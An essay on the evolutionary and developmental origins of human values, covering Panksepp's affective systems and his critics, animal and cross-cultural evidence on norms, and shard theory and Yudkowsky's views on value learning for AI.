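Research on PANIC/GRIEF began when Panksepp noticed that opioid withdrawal resembles the distress of a broken relationship. His group gave low doses of morphine to puppies that were crying after separation, and the puppies calmed down. The doses had to be low because a sedated puppy would stop crying even if the drug did not relieve its distress. Panksepp then proposed that the brain's own opioids underlie social attachment. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* reports that stimulating certain sites deep in the brain produces separation calls even in animals without a neocortex, but it warns against treating such a call as proof of grief.

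### Are there really seven?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that fear, anger and sadness are natural categories that exist in the brain before anyone names them. In 2006 she reviewed the research on people and found no consistent pattern in the brain or body that distinguished each emotion. On her theory, which *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* summarises, the brain builds an emotion from what it senses in the world, a general feeling from inside the body, and concepts learned from experience and other people. A pounding heart might be felt as fear before an operation and as excitement before a race.

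Panksepp (2007), in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, replied that brain scans were the wrong evidence to rely on. People have to lie still in a scanner, so they can't sob or lash out, and the most common scanning method is better at detecting quick thoughts than slow, strong feelings. Scans using a slower method had shown distinct patterns beneath the cortex when people relived intense emotions. He also complained that only about 2% of Barrett's references concerned emotion in animals, where researchers can cause an emotional state instead of just recording what accompanies it.

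In *Of Mice and Men*, Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues denied that the human evidence was merely correlational or that Barrett had ignored crucial findings. Barrett has also questioned how consistent the stimulation results are. In her notes on Panksepp on the website How Emotions Are Made, she quotes an account of such experiments. According to that account, many animals did nothing specific when stimulated, however carefully the researchers had placed the electrodes, and results varied a great deal even in rats.

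The evidence favours Panksepp's view that mammals inherit different circuits for different kinds of behaviour, because a general sense of good or bad does not easily explain why one electrode produces an attack and another a separation call. His count of seven systems is much less certain. *Affective Neuronal Selection* adds disgust and dominance to the list, while Panksepp thought that animals learn dominance. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects any short list of basic emotions and classifies emotions by the particular reward or punishment involved. Even Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to Panksepp, think it will take much more research to establish how many distinct primary feelings there are.

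The two sides also agree more than their tone suggests. Panksepp thought the inherited systems respond to very few things at first. A rat is born afraid of pain, sudden noises and the smell of cats, but it has to learn to fear the sight of a cat. That leaves plenty for experience and culture to add. In *Additional Corrections for Barrett et al. (2007)*, he suggested that the inherited emotions help the higher brain form ideas of what is important.

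### Danger without fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that mammals inherit circuits for dealing with danger, but objects to calling them fear circuits. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022) he calls them "defensive survival circuits" and argues that the feeling of fear comes from the cortex, which combines signals from these circuits with memories and an interpretation of the situation. When people see a threatening picture too briefly to notice it, their amygdala and body respond, yet they report no fear. Some people with a damaged amygdala can still have emotional experiences. Bacteria move away from harmful molecules, which can be explained without assuming that they feel fear.

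Panksepp saw no evidence for the extra step of the cortex turning these signals into feelings. He argued that if feelings arose in the cortex, stimulating it should be the easiest way to reward or punish an animal, but the deep regions need the least current. His supporters point to children born without a cerebral cortex who smile, laugh and cry at appropriate moments. LeDoux answers that such cases show that the children are awake and responsive, but not what, if anything, they experience.

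Their disagreement about consciousness can stay open here, because a rat that works to stop a current prefers it off, whatever the rat feels. Barrett's objection matters more to whether values are inherited. If she is right, mammals share little more than a tendency to find things pleasant or unpleasant, and most of what distinguishes one human emotion from another is learned. Even on Panksepp's account, the systems are only the beginnings of values, because a burst of FEAR is not yet a lasting preference for safety.

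### Air puffs in mice and people

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, compared emotional states in mice and people by aiming puffs of air at the eye. People called the puffs unpleasant. Both species blinked at once, then kept the eye partly closed for a while. In mice, this longer closure grew over a series of eight puffs and faded gradually, and the mice also became less interested in seeking a reward. Ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion, did not affect the blink but reduced the longer closure in both species. People on the drug still noticed the puffs but largely stopped minding them.

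The researchers then recorded from electrodes in the brains of mice and of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons. In both species, a signal spread across the brain very quickly after each puff, followed by longer-lasting activity. Ketamine preserved the fast signal but shortened the longer-lasting activity. In mice, this activity built up from puff to puff and took tens of seconds to fade after the last one.

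This is good evidence that an unpleasant event sets off a similar process in two quite different mammals, but the human sample is small. Sixteen patients received the puffs, and the brain analysis used only seven, whom the researchers selected because ketamine reduced their slow closure and the closure then recovered. Ketamine also shortened the mice's lasting response to a neutral tone, so it may weaken the brain's ability to sustain any activity, emotional or not.

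The experiment doesn't settle the argument between Panksepp and Barrett either, because its results fit both a shared FEAR system and a shared capacity for displeasure. But one result is harder for Panksepp to explain. Mice showed less of the slow, emotional eye closure when the researchers inhibited a part of the thalamus that carries touch signals from the eye to the cortex. The cortex may contribute more to ordinary emotion than the operated rats would suggest.

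### A first guess about what people want

Sarma and Hay want to use Panksepp's work to help machines understand people. They divide human values into three parts. The first comes from what people share with other mammals, such as a drive to look after their young. The second comes from human cognition, which lets people save for a grandchild who hasn't been born. The third comes from history and includes customs such as the elaborate rules that many cultures have about preparing food. Children can learn these customs without living through the events that produced them.

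The machine they have in mind would use inverse reinforcement learning. It would watch what people choose and work out which goals would make those choices sensible. But many goals fit the same choices. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but fails to recognise that the family loves it. If the robot started out expecting people to form attachments, it could need fewer examples and make fewer disastrous mistakes while learning.

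Suppose a machine sees a father get up at night to check on a baby who isn't crying, and he is ten times as likely to do this if he cares about the baby as if he only wants quiet. By Bayes' rule, the machine should multiply its odds that he cares by ten. If it started with even odds, they are now ten to one. If it started at nine to one, because mammals usually care for their young, they are now ninety to one. But suppose the father only wants quiet, and the machine instead sees him do something ten times as likely on that explanation. A machine that started with even odds would then favour the right explanation by ten to one, while one that started at nine to one for care would be almost undecided. A mammalian starting assumption therefore helps the machine with typical people but slows it down with unusual ones.

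The division into three parts is rough. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), by the same two authors and a third, calls it "one possible framing", mentions Barrett's criticisms, and asks for a programme to repeat the most important experiments. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposes a different division into reward systems that all mammals share, human elaborations of them such as storytelling and gift-giving, and the products of deliberation. The parts are hard to separate in a real person because, by Panksepp's own account, learning and thought regulate the inherited systems as the brain matures.

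Sarma and Hay place historical accident in the third part, culture. They suggest that a machine with a mammalian core might come to share some cultural values as it developed. But the mammalian core is also a product of history, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

### Bodies, sex and dependent young

People are mammals, so mammalian values are a reasonable starting point for guessing what people want. They are a poor guide to what an unrelated agent would want for itself, because rats, cats and people inherited the same circuits from a common ancestor rather than evolving them separately. This holds even if some of the systems are older than mammals. *Trauma, personality structure and psychopathology* traces SEEKING, FEAR, LUST and anger back to reptiles, and treats the other three as mammalian additions.

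LeDoux distinguishes the problems that every organism faces from the circuits that solve them. Every organism has to manage energy and fluids, avoid harm and reproduce, but the circuits that do these jobs depend on the kind of body it has. Flies, for example, freeze in the face of danger without an amygdala. A problem can therefore be widespread even when a particular solution is inherited. Whether an agent without mammalian ancestors would acquire something like one of the seven systems depends on whether it faces the problem that system solves.

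LUST is the easiest of these systems to classify. It gets animals to find mates, so an agent that reproduces by copying, or doesn't reproduce at all, has no use for it.

CARE depends almost as heavily on biology. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) describes it as a bond strong enough to last through young mammals' long dependence on their parents. Many birds also feed helpless chicks and probably evolved this care separately, so parental care may well be convergent among animals whose young die if left alone. An artificial agent with no offspring doesn't meet that condition. It might protect a person or another machine because they are useful to it, but most parents value a child for its own sake.

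PANIC/GRIEF solves the same problem from the infant's side. A puppy that has lost its mother cries, which helps her find it. Any agent that relies on a partner has reason to notice when the partner disappears, but it could notice without suffering. Human grief also continues after a death, when calling can't bring the person back, and that part of it may be a by-product of a system that evolved to reunite living animals.

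FEAR and RAGE are harder to classify because each is a bodily solution to a general problem. Most agents with plans have some reason to avoid damage, but they would not therefore share a newborn rat's fear of the smell of cats. RAGE helps animals compete for resources and defend them. Two programs that need the same computing time also compete, and either might sometimes benefit from retaliating, but neither would need the surge of arousal that prepares an animal to bite.

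Panksepp studied PLAY as rough-and-tumble play. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* suggests that it teaches young mammals physical skills, their place among others and how to cope with losing. An agent without a body or companions would have little reason to play this way. But bees roll balls and octopuses push bottles around, so a broader tendency to try things out when nothing is at stake may not need a mammalian brain or a social life.

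Of the seven systems, SEEKING is the least tied to mammalian biology. Animals explore to find food, mates and shelter, but any agent that doesn't already know where to find what it needs has a reason to explore. An unrelated agent would therefore be more likely to acquire some form of SEEKING than any of the other six, though it wouldn't need dopamine to do so.

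## Values found only in humans

People also care about things that none of Panksepp's seven systems obviously explains. They punish wrongs done to others, send money to people they will never meet, keep rules when nobody is watching, refuse to sell what they hold sacred, make art, and tell jokes. If other animals do none of this, each of these values has a single known origin, so comparing species can't show whether it is accidental. Comparing human societies may help, since each has had its own history.

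### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Many animals retaliate when another animal robs them. In third-party punishment, the punisher gives something up to punish an offence that did them no harm. People seem to value such punishment for its own sake. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes laboratory games in which adults paid to punish someone who, they believed, would never find out, so they can't have hoped to teach the offender a lesson. The desire to punish may also appear very early in life. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-olds a screen where a stone crushed whichever figure they looked at, and report that the infants punished antisocial figures. A glance is weak evidence of a wish for justice, but babies that young have had little time to learn about punishment.

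*No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) reports the most direct test of whether chimpanzees punish theft from others. The chimpanzees could collapse a tray to stop a thief from eating the food it had stolen. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food was their own, but not when it belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative.

Chimpanzees sometimes break up other animals' fights. Von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, found that in one group only the two top males did so. In three other groups, high-ranking animals of both sexes intervened, but rarely, and mostly when the group was unstable. The researchers suggest this may reflect "community concern". However, *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that an arbitrator also benefits from a calm group, and that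 high rank makes intervening safer. Kurzban, in *Impartial Chimps?*, doubts that a chimpanzee would turn on a close ally who had hurt an outsider, which real impartiality would require.

In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) think the clearest animal case of third-party punishment comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish. Cleaners are tempted to eat the client's mucus instead, and when a female does so, her male partner chases her. But her bite tends to drive the client away before the male can finish his meal, so he has a personal stake in punishing her.

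The newest claim comes from *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* (Mikami, Kigami and colleagues, 2024). A caretaker petted and played with 16 rats almost daily, while 16 of their litter-mates grew up normally. Each rat watched one mouse attack another and could then approach them. The normal rats kept away. The petted rats repeatedly held the attacker down without hurting it, even when it fought back, and it attacked less often. The petted rats were also less anxious in a maze test, so they may just have been more willing to approach a fight. Gently restraining an attacker is also closer to helping than to punishing.

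None of these animals clearly punishes on another's behalf. Andrews and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about whether humans routinely do so outside rich Western societies or outside economic games.

### Strangers, duties and sacred things

There is better evidence that animals show concern for strangers. Mice groom distressed strangers. Rats seldom free a trapped stranger of an unfamiliar breed, although some did when a divider kept the two apart afterwards. In 2013, the primatologists Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare found that bonobos would give up food to be with a bonobo they had never met, but not if they couldn't interact with it. Animals haven't shown concern for a stranger they will never encounter, and they may have no way of learning that such a stranger exists. This concern isn't very strong in people either. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven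 societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) describe moral judgement as parochial, meaning that it gives more weight to nearby events.

The best evidence for something like duty in other animals is that they conform to local customs even when this leaves them worse off. Researchers trained groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink corn. Infants adopted their own group's colour, and monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched, although both colours were available. Chimpanzees that join a new group sometimes give up a good tool material for the worse one their new group uses.

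An animal that joins a new group might copy the locals simply because they usually know what is safe to eat. Andrews and colleagues count a custom as a norm only if the group maintains it by rewarding conformity or penalizing deviation, and they say that researchers generally haven't recorded what happens to animals that deviate. One immigrant chimpanzee who took up the local females' cross-armed walk fitted in better than another who did not, but this compares only two animals. A duty also requires more than a norm, because someone with a sense of duty follows the rule even when no one is watching and there is no reward.

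A sacred value is one that its holder won't trade for anything. Some killer whales in the north-east Pacific keep hunting chinook salmon as the stocks decline, although other fish are available. This resembles a human food taboo, but the whales may lack the skills to hunt anything else. Chimpanzees in West Africa throw stones at particular trees until the stones pile up, and some commentators have compared these trees to shrines. To support that comparison, researchers would have to show that chimpanzees refuse a good reward for leaving the trees alone.

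### Hunting partners and rival groups

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes that human morality began when early humans came to depend on foraging together, several hundred thousand years ago. Anyone who hogged the catch would struggle to find a partner next time. Partners also learned that either of them could fill any role in a hunt, and that each role had the same standard whoever filled it. Tomasello thinks this led to the sense that "we" have a joint goal and owe each other effort and a fair share. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended this "we" to everyone who shared their customs, including strangers. Breaking a custom then became an offence against the group, and any member could object to it.

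Experiments with children support parts of this account. Three-year-olds divide rewards more equally after working together for them than after a windfall, but chimpanzees do not. Children of that age also protest when a puppet plays a new game wrongly, even though the mistake doesn't harm them. The primatologist Christophe Boesch disputes the contrast with apes because he thinks chimpanzees in the Taï Forest hunt monkeys with a shared goal. Tomasello thinks each chimpanzee is pursuing the monkey for itself. Wolves and lions also depend on group hunting but haven't developed anything like human norms, so interdependence can't be enough. Tomasello's account also requires minds that can represent a partner's role as well as their own.

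The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson give culture a larger role. On their account, people survive by copying skills and customs that no individual could invent alone. Groups therefore develop different rules, and punishment can stabilise almost any rule, useful or not. Groups whose rules support cooperation then tend to conquer their neighbours, attract migrants or be imitated. Within these groups, people who learn the rules quickly and feel ashamed to break them do better, so genes that favour these tendencies spread. This process is called gene–culture coevolution. Dairy farming similarly favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood.

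The economist Herbert Gintis adds another possible cause in a comment printed with *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). Once people had lethal weapons for hunting, any man could kill any other man who was asleep. This made it easier to punish a bully and harder to rule by strength, so leaders had to persuade instead.

Competition between groups probably spreads customs slowly. In 1995, Boyd, Richerson and a colleague used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the destruction of rival groups. That is fast enough to shape human prehistory but too slow to explain many recent moral changes.

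The two accounts are compatible, since Tomasello also gives group competition a role, but their predictions differ. People everywhere should share a rough sense of fairness if it began between foraging partners, before groups had elaborate cultures, but it should vary with how each group lives if groups built it up from competing customs.

### A day's wages in fifteen societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) tested how much behavior in the ultimatum game varies between societies. Field researchers in twelve countries ran the game with people from fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player receives a day or two's wages and offers part of the money to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above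 zero, so a selfish first player should offer almost nothing.

No society behaved like that, but average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money, whereas averages in industrial societies are usually close to 44%. The table lists five of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation or sharing beyond the family |
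| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | 27% | 8 of 29 | Hunters share meat, but many do so only for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | Families are almost entirely independent |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift creates a debt and lowers one's standing |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their kill for the whole camp to share |

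The highest offers came from the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more. The Au and Gnau, neighbouring peoples of New Guinea, refused offers of more than half about as often as unfairly low ones. They could have been refusing because they didn't want to owe the other player, whereas Americans in a laboratory would refuse because they felt cheated.

Differences in how much people gained from working with others outside the family, and in how much they relied on markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between groups. A person's age, sex and relative wealth did not predict offers. The 68% figure deserves some caution because the researchers ranked the groups on both measures themselves and had only about fifteen groups. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to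 start markets.

Henrich has since argued that the game measures norms for dealing with strangers over money, not how moral people are. Somebody who makes a low offer and never refuses free money may be looking after their family at a stranger's expense. He adds that chimpanzees, which don't refuse low offers, turned out to be the closest match to the selfish player of economics textbooks.

These results are good evidence that an equal split is not a fixed human value. They fit gene–culture coevolution better than the idea that our sense of fairness was complete before groups diverged. But even the lowest average offers were above a quarter of the total, and in almost every group people offered more than was needed to avoid refusals. A willingness to share may therefore be common to all people, while the size of the share depends on local history.

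### Seven rules in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues argue that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they list seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of sixty societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, for passages that judged any of these behaviours good or bad. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of fearlessness.

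The test was lenient. Coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and many of the behaviours were described in words that already implied approval, such as "being a loving mother" or "not thieving". Calling something theft, for example, usually implies that people object to it. Respect for property turned up in 90% of the societies but fairness in only 15%, based on 17 passages. Curry and colleagues point out that they counted a division as fairness only if it settled a dispute, and that better-documented societies yielded more of the seven values, so a society with no passage about a value may still have held it.

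Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies with a program that counted words from prepared lists. The program found most of the seven values in most societies, but with many false alarms. In the original sixty societies, it detected fairness in 58%, nearly four times the share human readers found. The counterexamples are more informative than the totals. The !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and admire healers instead of brave warriors. Pashtun adults encourage children to steal and praise successful theft as self-reliance.

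Alfano and colleagues treat most such cases as conflicts between the seven values, with bravery outranking property. That may be right, but two societies that approve of all seven values can still act very differently if they rank them differently, and Curry and colleagues could not measure ranking. In another comment on Curry and colleagues' study, the philosopher David Wong cites Confucius, who said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, and the later Confucian Xunzi, who told sons to follow righteousness over their fathers. People need some answer to this conflict in order to cooperate, but it is not obvious that they need a particular one.

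Other commentators object that much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom regards many sexual prohibitions as a biological accident that arises when people mistake disgust, which evolved for other purposes, for moral insight. Curry and colleagues reply that people moralise disgust only where avoiding something solves a cooperative problem, such as the spread of disease, but they admit they have not yet tested this. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban point to India's ban on killing cows, which they say has caused hunger, and to bans on selling kidneys, which prevent deals that could benefit both sides. The anthropologist Marvin Harris, however, argued that the cow-killing ban protected farmers' supply of plough animals and milk.

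A larger problem is that all sixty societies are human, so their agreement could come from common descent. Their agreement is evidence that human societies have rarely lost these values, but it isn't evidence that another species would develop them.

### Rules that accept no excuses

Many moral rules forbid an act whatever the circumstances, even though a rule with sensible exceptions would usually do more good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) explains this rigidity with a model of reputation. In its example, if two roommates each clean when they have time, a lazy one can claim to be busy. If one cleans on Sundays and the other on Thursdays, whoever misses a day has clearly failed to do their share.

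In the model, a person gives up *γ* by contributing and gains *b* by winning the next person's trust. People differ in patience, *δ*, which is the value they put on a future benefit compared with an immediate one. Under the rigid rule, anyone who fails to contribute always loses the next person's trust, so an unburdened person contributes if *δ* is at least *γ/b*. Under the flexible rule, a shirker passes for someone in real difficulty with probability *ε*, so an unburdened person contributes only if *δ* is at least *γ/((1 − ε)b)*. If *γ* is 0.5, *b* is 2 and *ε* is 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.42. Unburdened people with patience between those thresholds contribute under the rigid rule but make excuses under the flexible one. The drawback of the rigid rule is that some people contribute even when illness or overwork makes it more of a burden than it is worth.

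Only the flexible rule is stable when most people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, and only the rigid rule is stable when people are less patient and excuses are easier to fake. Between these conditions both are stable, and which one a society adopts could depend on its history. This is only a model, but it offers a reason why an unrelated species with hidden motives might also develop strict duties, though not why people attach such a duty to a cow.

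### Art, jokes and arbitrary tastes

Male bowerbirds build and decorate structures where females come to choose a mate. Great bowerbirds set out stones and bones with the larger ones farther from the entrance, and when researchers reversed the order, the males restored it. An animal can therefore arrange objects to please an audience, although among bowerbirds only males do this, and only for courtship. Humour also has animal roots. Apes make laughing sounds when tickled, and all the great apes tease, for instance by holding out an object, snatching it back and watching the other's face. Humans probably inherited laughter and teasing from an ancestor they share with other apes, but only humans appear to enjoy absurd stories about people who aren't present.

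The biologist Ronald Fisher explained how courtship could produce an arbitrary taste. Suppose some peahens slightly prefer long tails. They mate with long-tailed males, so their chicks tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. Long-tailed sons attract more mates, which spreads both sets of genes. As the preference becomes more common, long-tailed males gain an even greater mating advantage. This runaway process stops when the harm the tail does to males' survival outweighs the extra matings it brings.

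In 1981, the biologist Russell Lande developed a mathematical version in which choosing a mate does not reduce the female's survival or fertility. A population can settle anywhere along a line of possible combinations of tail and preference, and chance can move it along that line. Two identical populations could therefore end up with different tastes, which would make those tastes accidents in the full sense. Later models found that even a small reduction in choosy females' survival or fertility can rule out most of these outcomes.

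The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that human art and humour began as courtship displays. If so, runaway selection may have made some of our tastes arbitrary. But small children enjoy songs, and adults enjoy the work of dead composers, so courtship is at best part of the explanation.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed a rival view, in which beauty depends on what an observer can learn. A steady tick is dull because the listener has nothing left to discover in it, and static is dull because it has no pattern to discover. A melody is enjoyable while the listener is still getting better at predicting it. Any learner with limited memory might develop such a taste, even if it doesn't need to attract a mate. This view explains well why music so often mixes repetition with surprise, but it explains poorly why one tradition prefers a particular scale. A history of mating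 or fashion explains that preference better.

### What another norm-making species would share

An unrelated species whose members hold each other to common rules would need some way to put pressure on rule-breakers, or the rules would lapse. Third parties would probably join in, because a victim is often too weak to act alone. The pressure could be nonviolent. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* reports that human societies with more cooperative norms tend to favour gossip over physical confrontation. Members of this species would also benefit from learning local rules quickly and keeping them reliably, so something like duty is likely. Rules about returning favours and sharing joint gains are also likely. These are predictions from the problems such a species would face, since humans are the only clear example of one.

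The content of the rules is more likely to be just one of several possible outcomes. Our imaginary species would need some expectation about how to divide a catch, but the ultimatum games give little reason to think it would expect an equal split. It might treat some things as beyond price, but probably not the human body or cattle. Its sexual rules would depend on how it reproduced, and it might like learnable patterns in art, as we do, without sharing any of our styles.

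Concern for distant strangers is the value another species would be most likely to lack. A group can enforce its rules while caring about nobody outside it, and competition between groups might even favour such indifference. Perhaps people came to value generosity for itself because it won them a good reputation, and then applied it to strangers who could never return the favour. Extending generosity to strangers depended on how human minds generalise, and on trade, religion and argument, so another species might not have done it.

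## How inborn rewards become adult values

Nobody is born wanting to vote or give to charity, but researchers disagree about how much learning contributes to adult values. If genes specify most values in detail, a learner without those genes is unlikely to share those values. But if genes supply only a few simple rewards and learning builds values from them, another learner with similar rewards and experiences might develop similar values.

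The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. It has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair can take four forms, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. But this doesn't show that genes leave values to learning, because short instructions can produce an intricate result. People's hearts are much alike, for example, even though genes don't specify the position of every heart cell.

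### Shard theory

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that people learn most of their values. Their "shard theory" assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random. The brain gradually builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next. Circuits specified by the genes send a reward signal when something simple happens, such as sugar reaching a hungry baby's tongue. The signal strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, making them more likely in similar situations.

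Suppose a toddler, Ana, has an inborn circuit that crudely detects smiles and responds with reward. (Pope and Turner offer such a circuit only as a possibility.) One day she holds out a block to a boy, Ben, and he smiles. The reward strengthens what her brain was just doing, so the next time Ben is in front of her, she is a little more likely to hold something out to him. At this stage she has only a reflex, and she does nothing about Ben when he is out of sight.

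As Ana's model of the world improves, she learns that Ben still exists when he goes behind the bookcase. One day she walks round it and finds him, and they play. The reward now strengthens both the thought that Ben is behind the bookcase and the decision to go there. After many such episodes she can make plans that involve him, such as asking to go to the park on the day he usually goes. Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for a collection of tendencies that similar rewards have built up, which can be as narrow as a habit of reaching for juice. They define "value" broadly enough to include a liking for doughnuts, but here a shard counts as a value only if it guides choices across many situations.

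On this account, Ana comes to care about Ben rather than the reward signal, because she was thinking about Ben when the reward arrived and knew nothing about a smile circuit. Suppose someone offers her, years later, a brain wire that would keep the circuit firing all day. She can foresee that she would stop seeing Ben, so her liking for him gives her a reason to refuse. She now values Ben's company for its own sake, although the inborn reward responded only to smiles.

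Shards also compete. If Ana is thirsty while Ben is calling from the garden, one shard pulls her towards the kitchen and another towards the garden. Turning back and forth gets her neither juice nor Ben, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, though they think most shards are no more sophisticated than a thermostat. A few can look ahead, as when a preference for health leads an adult to avoid the supermarket aisle with the sweets because seeing them would trigger a craving.

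The theory predicts that a preference will be strongest in situations like those that produced it. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that this is because people were rewarded for helping children mostly face to face. If that is right, we don't need a special adaptation for ignoring distant strangers to explain why people have little concern for them.

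Such explanations are easy to invent after the fact. As an example of something their theory rules out, Pope and Turner note that it gives no reason for people to become timid near tall sunflowers. This is a weak test, because hardly any theory would predict that. Real cases have been harder to explain. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner replied "I don't know" and suggested that imitation might contribute. Turner also conceded that inborn mechanisms better explain why a mother animal tends her first litter immediately, after pregnancy hormones have changed her brain.

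Turner made the same concession about an experiment on salt, which Pope described in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats fled from the sprayer. They then gave the rats an injection that mimics severe salt deficiency, and the rats went straight back to the sprayer, although they had never benefited from salt. Pope thinks genes build a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, and that this circuit had learned to respond to the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, a second inborn mechanism makes whatever the circuit responds to attractive. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that genes do more than supply crude rewards, because they can also change how an animal feels about something it has learned.

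### A thousand shards of desire

Turner took the word "shard" from *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that asks why people don't simply want what selection favours. Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies carried by relatives, a standard biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Nobody had this concept before the twentieth century, and people who learn about it still use contraception.

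In Yudkowsky's account, animals had rewards long before they could reason about distant consequences. Selection can favour a brain that finds eating sugar immediately rewarding, even though the animal can't work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps it alive through winter to mate in spring. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a single goal would have meant redesigning the brain, and selection works by small changes. People therefore inherited "a thousand shards of desire", each left over from something that once correlated with reproduction.

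In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful mind lacking just one of these values could produce a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. A mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want to feel that it had helped a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone. He argues that more than one value is essential in this way, but doesn't claim that all of them are.

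Whether this is right depends on how values combine. Suppose a mind divides 100 units of effort between the quality of experiences, *q*, and their variety, *v*, and the result is worth *q* × *v* to people. People would do best with 50 of each, which is worth 2,500. A mind that cared only about quality would spend all 100 on it, which is worth zero. But if the result were worth *q* + *v*, both choices would give 100, and leaving out variety would do no harm.

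Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because variety seems to multiply the worth of good experiences instead of adding to it. They also depend on a mind that controls everything and pursues its aims to the limit, whereas a person who never gets bored does little harm in a world full of people who do.

Some critics answer that boredom would survive anyway, because any agent with difficult goals has to avoid getting stuck. Yudkowsky replies that such an agent would explore only as much as it needed to, then keep repeating the best option it had found. People, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake.

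Pope accepts that people might overlook some essential value, but he takes this as a reason to copy the process that forms human values instead of writing down a list. He compares the choice to copying a painting. A photograph matches the visible colours more exactly, but a second painter would also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes, which the photographer might not have thought to record. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera gives finer control over whatever it records. Copying the process is also difficult in practice because nobody yet knows what all the inborn human rewards are.

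Yudkowsky and Turner agree that evolution left people with many wants instead of one. Yudkowsky ties these wants closely to the rewards that selection favoured, whereas Turner thinks adult values are less like adaptations than like accidental products of a simple learning process. If Turner is right, many values are by-products that depend on accidents in a person's life, such as whom they meet, as well as accidents in the history of the species.

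### What twins can show

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory understates the role of genes. He cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Political values are about 40% heritable, and studies have also found some heritability in religious and moral values.

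Heritability has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Gamma and Liebrenz explain in *Rethinking heritability* that behavioural geneticists use it for the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic variation. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between the identical twins' correlation and the fraternal twins' correlation. If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the estimated heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.4.

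Heritability measures only differences between people, so this figure does not mean that genes produced 40% of anybody's politics. We can also learn little from it about values that everyone shares. If upbringing alone explained why some parents love their children more than others, the heritability of parental love would be zero, even if genes ensured that every parent felt some. Heritability is therefore of limited help in judging whether another kind of learner could share human values, which depends largely on what people have in common.

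The estimates may also be too high. Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared family environment as heritability. For example, a gene might make children interested in politics only if their parents discuss the news. Identical twins share both the gene and the parents, so they resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, and the model attributes the whole effect to genes.

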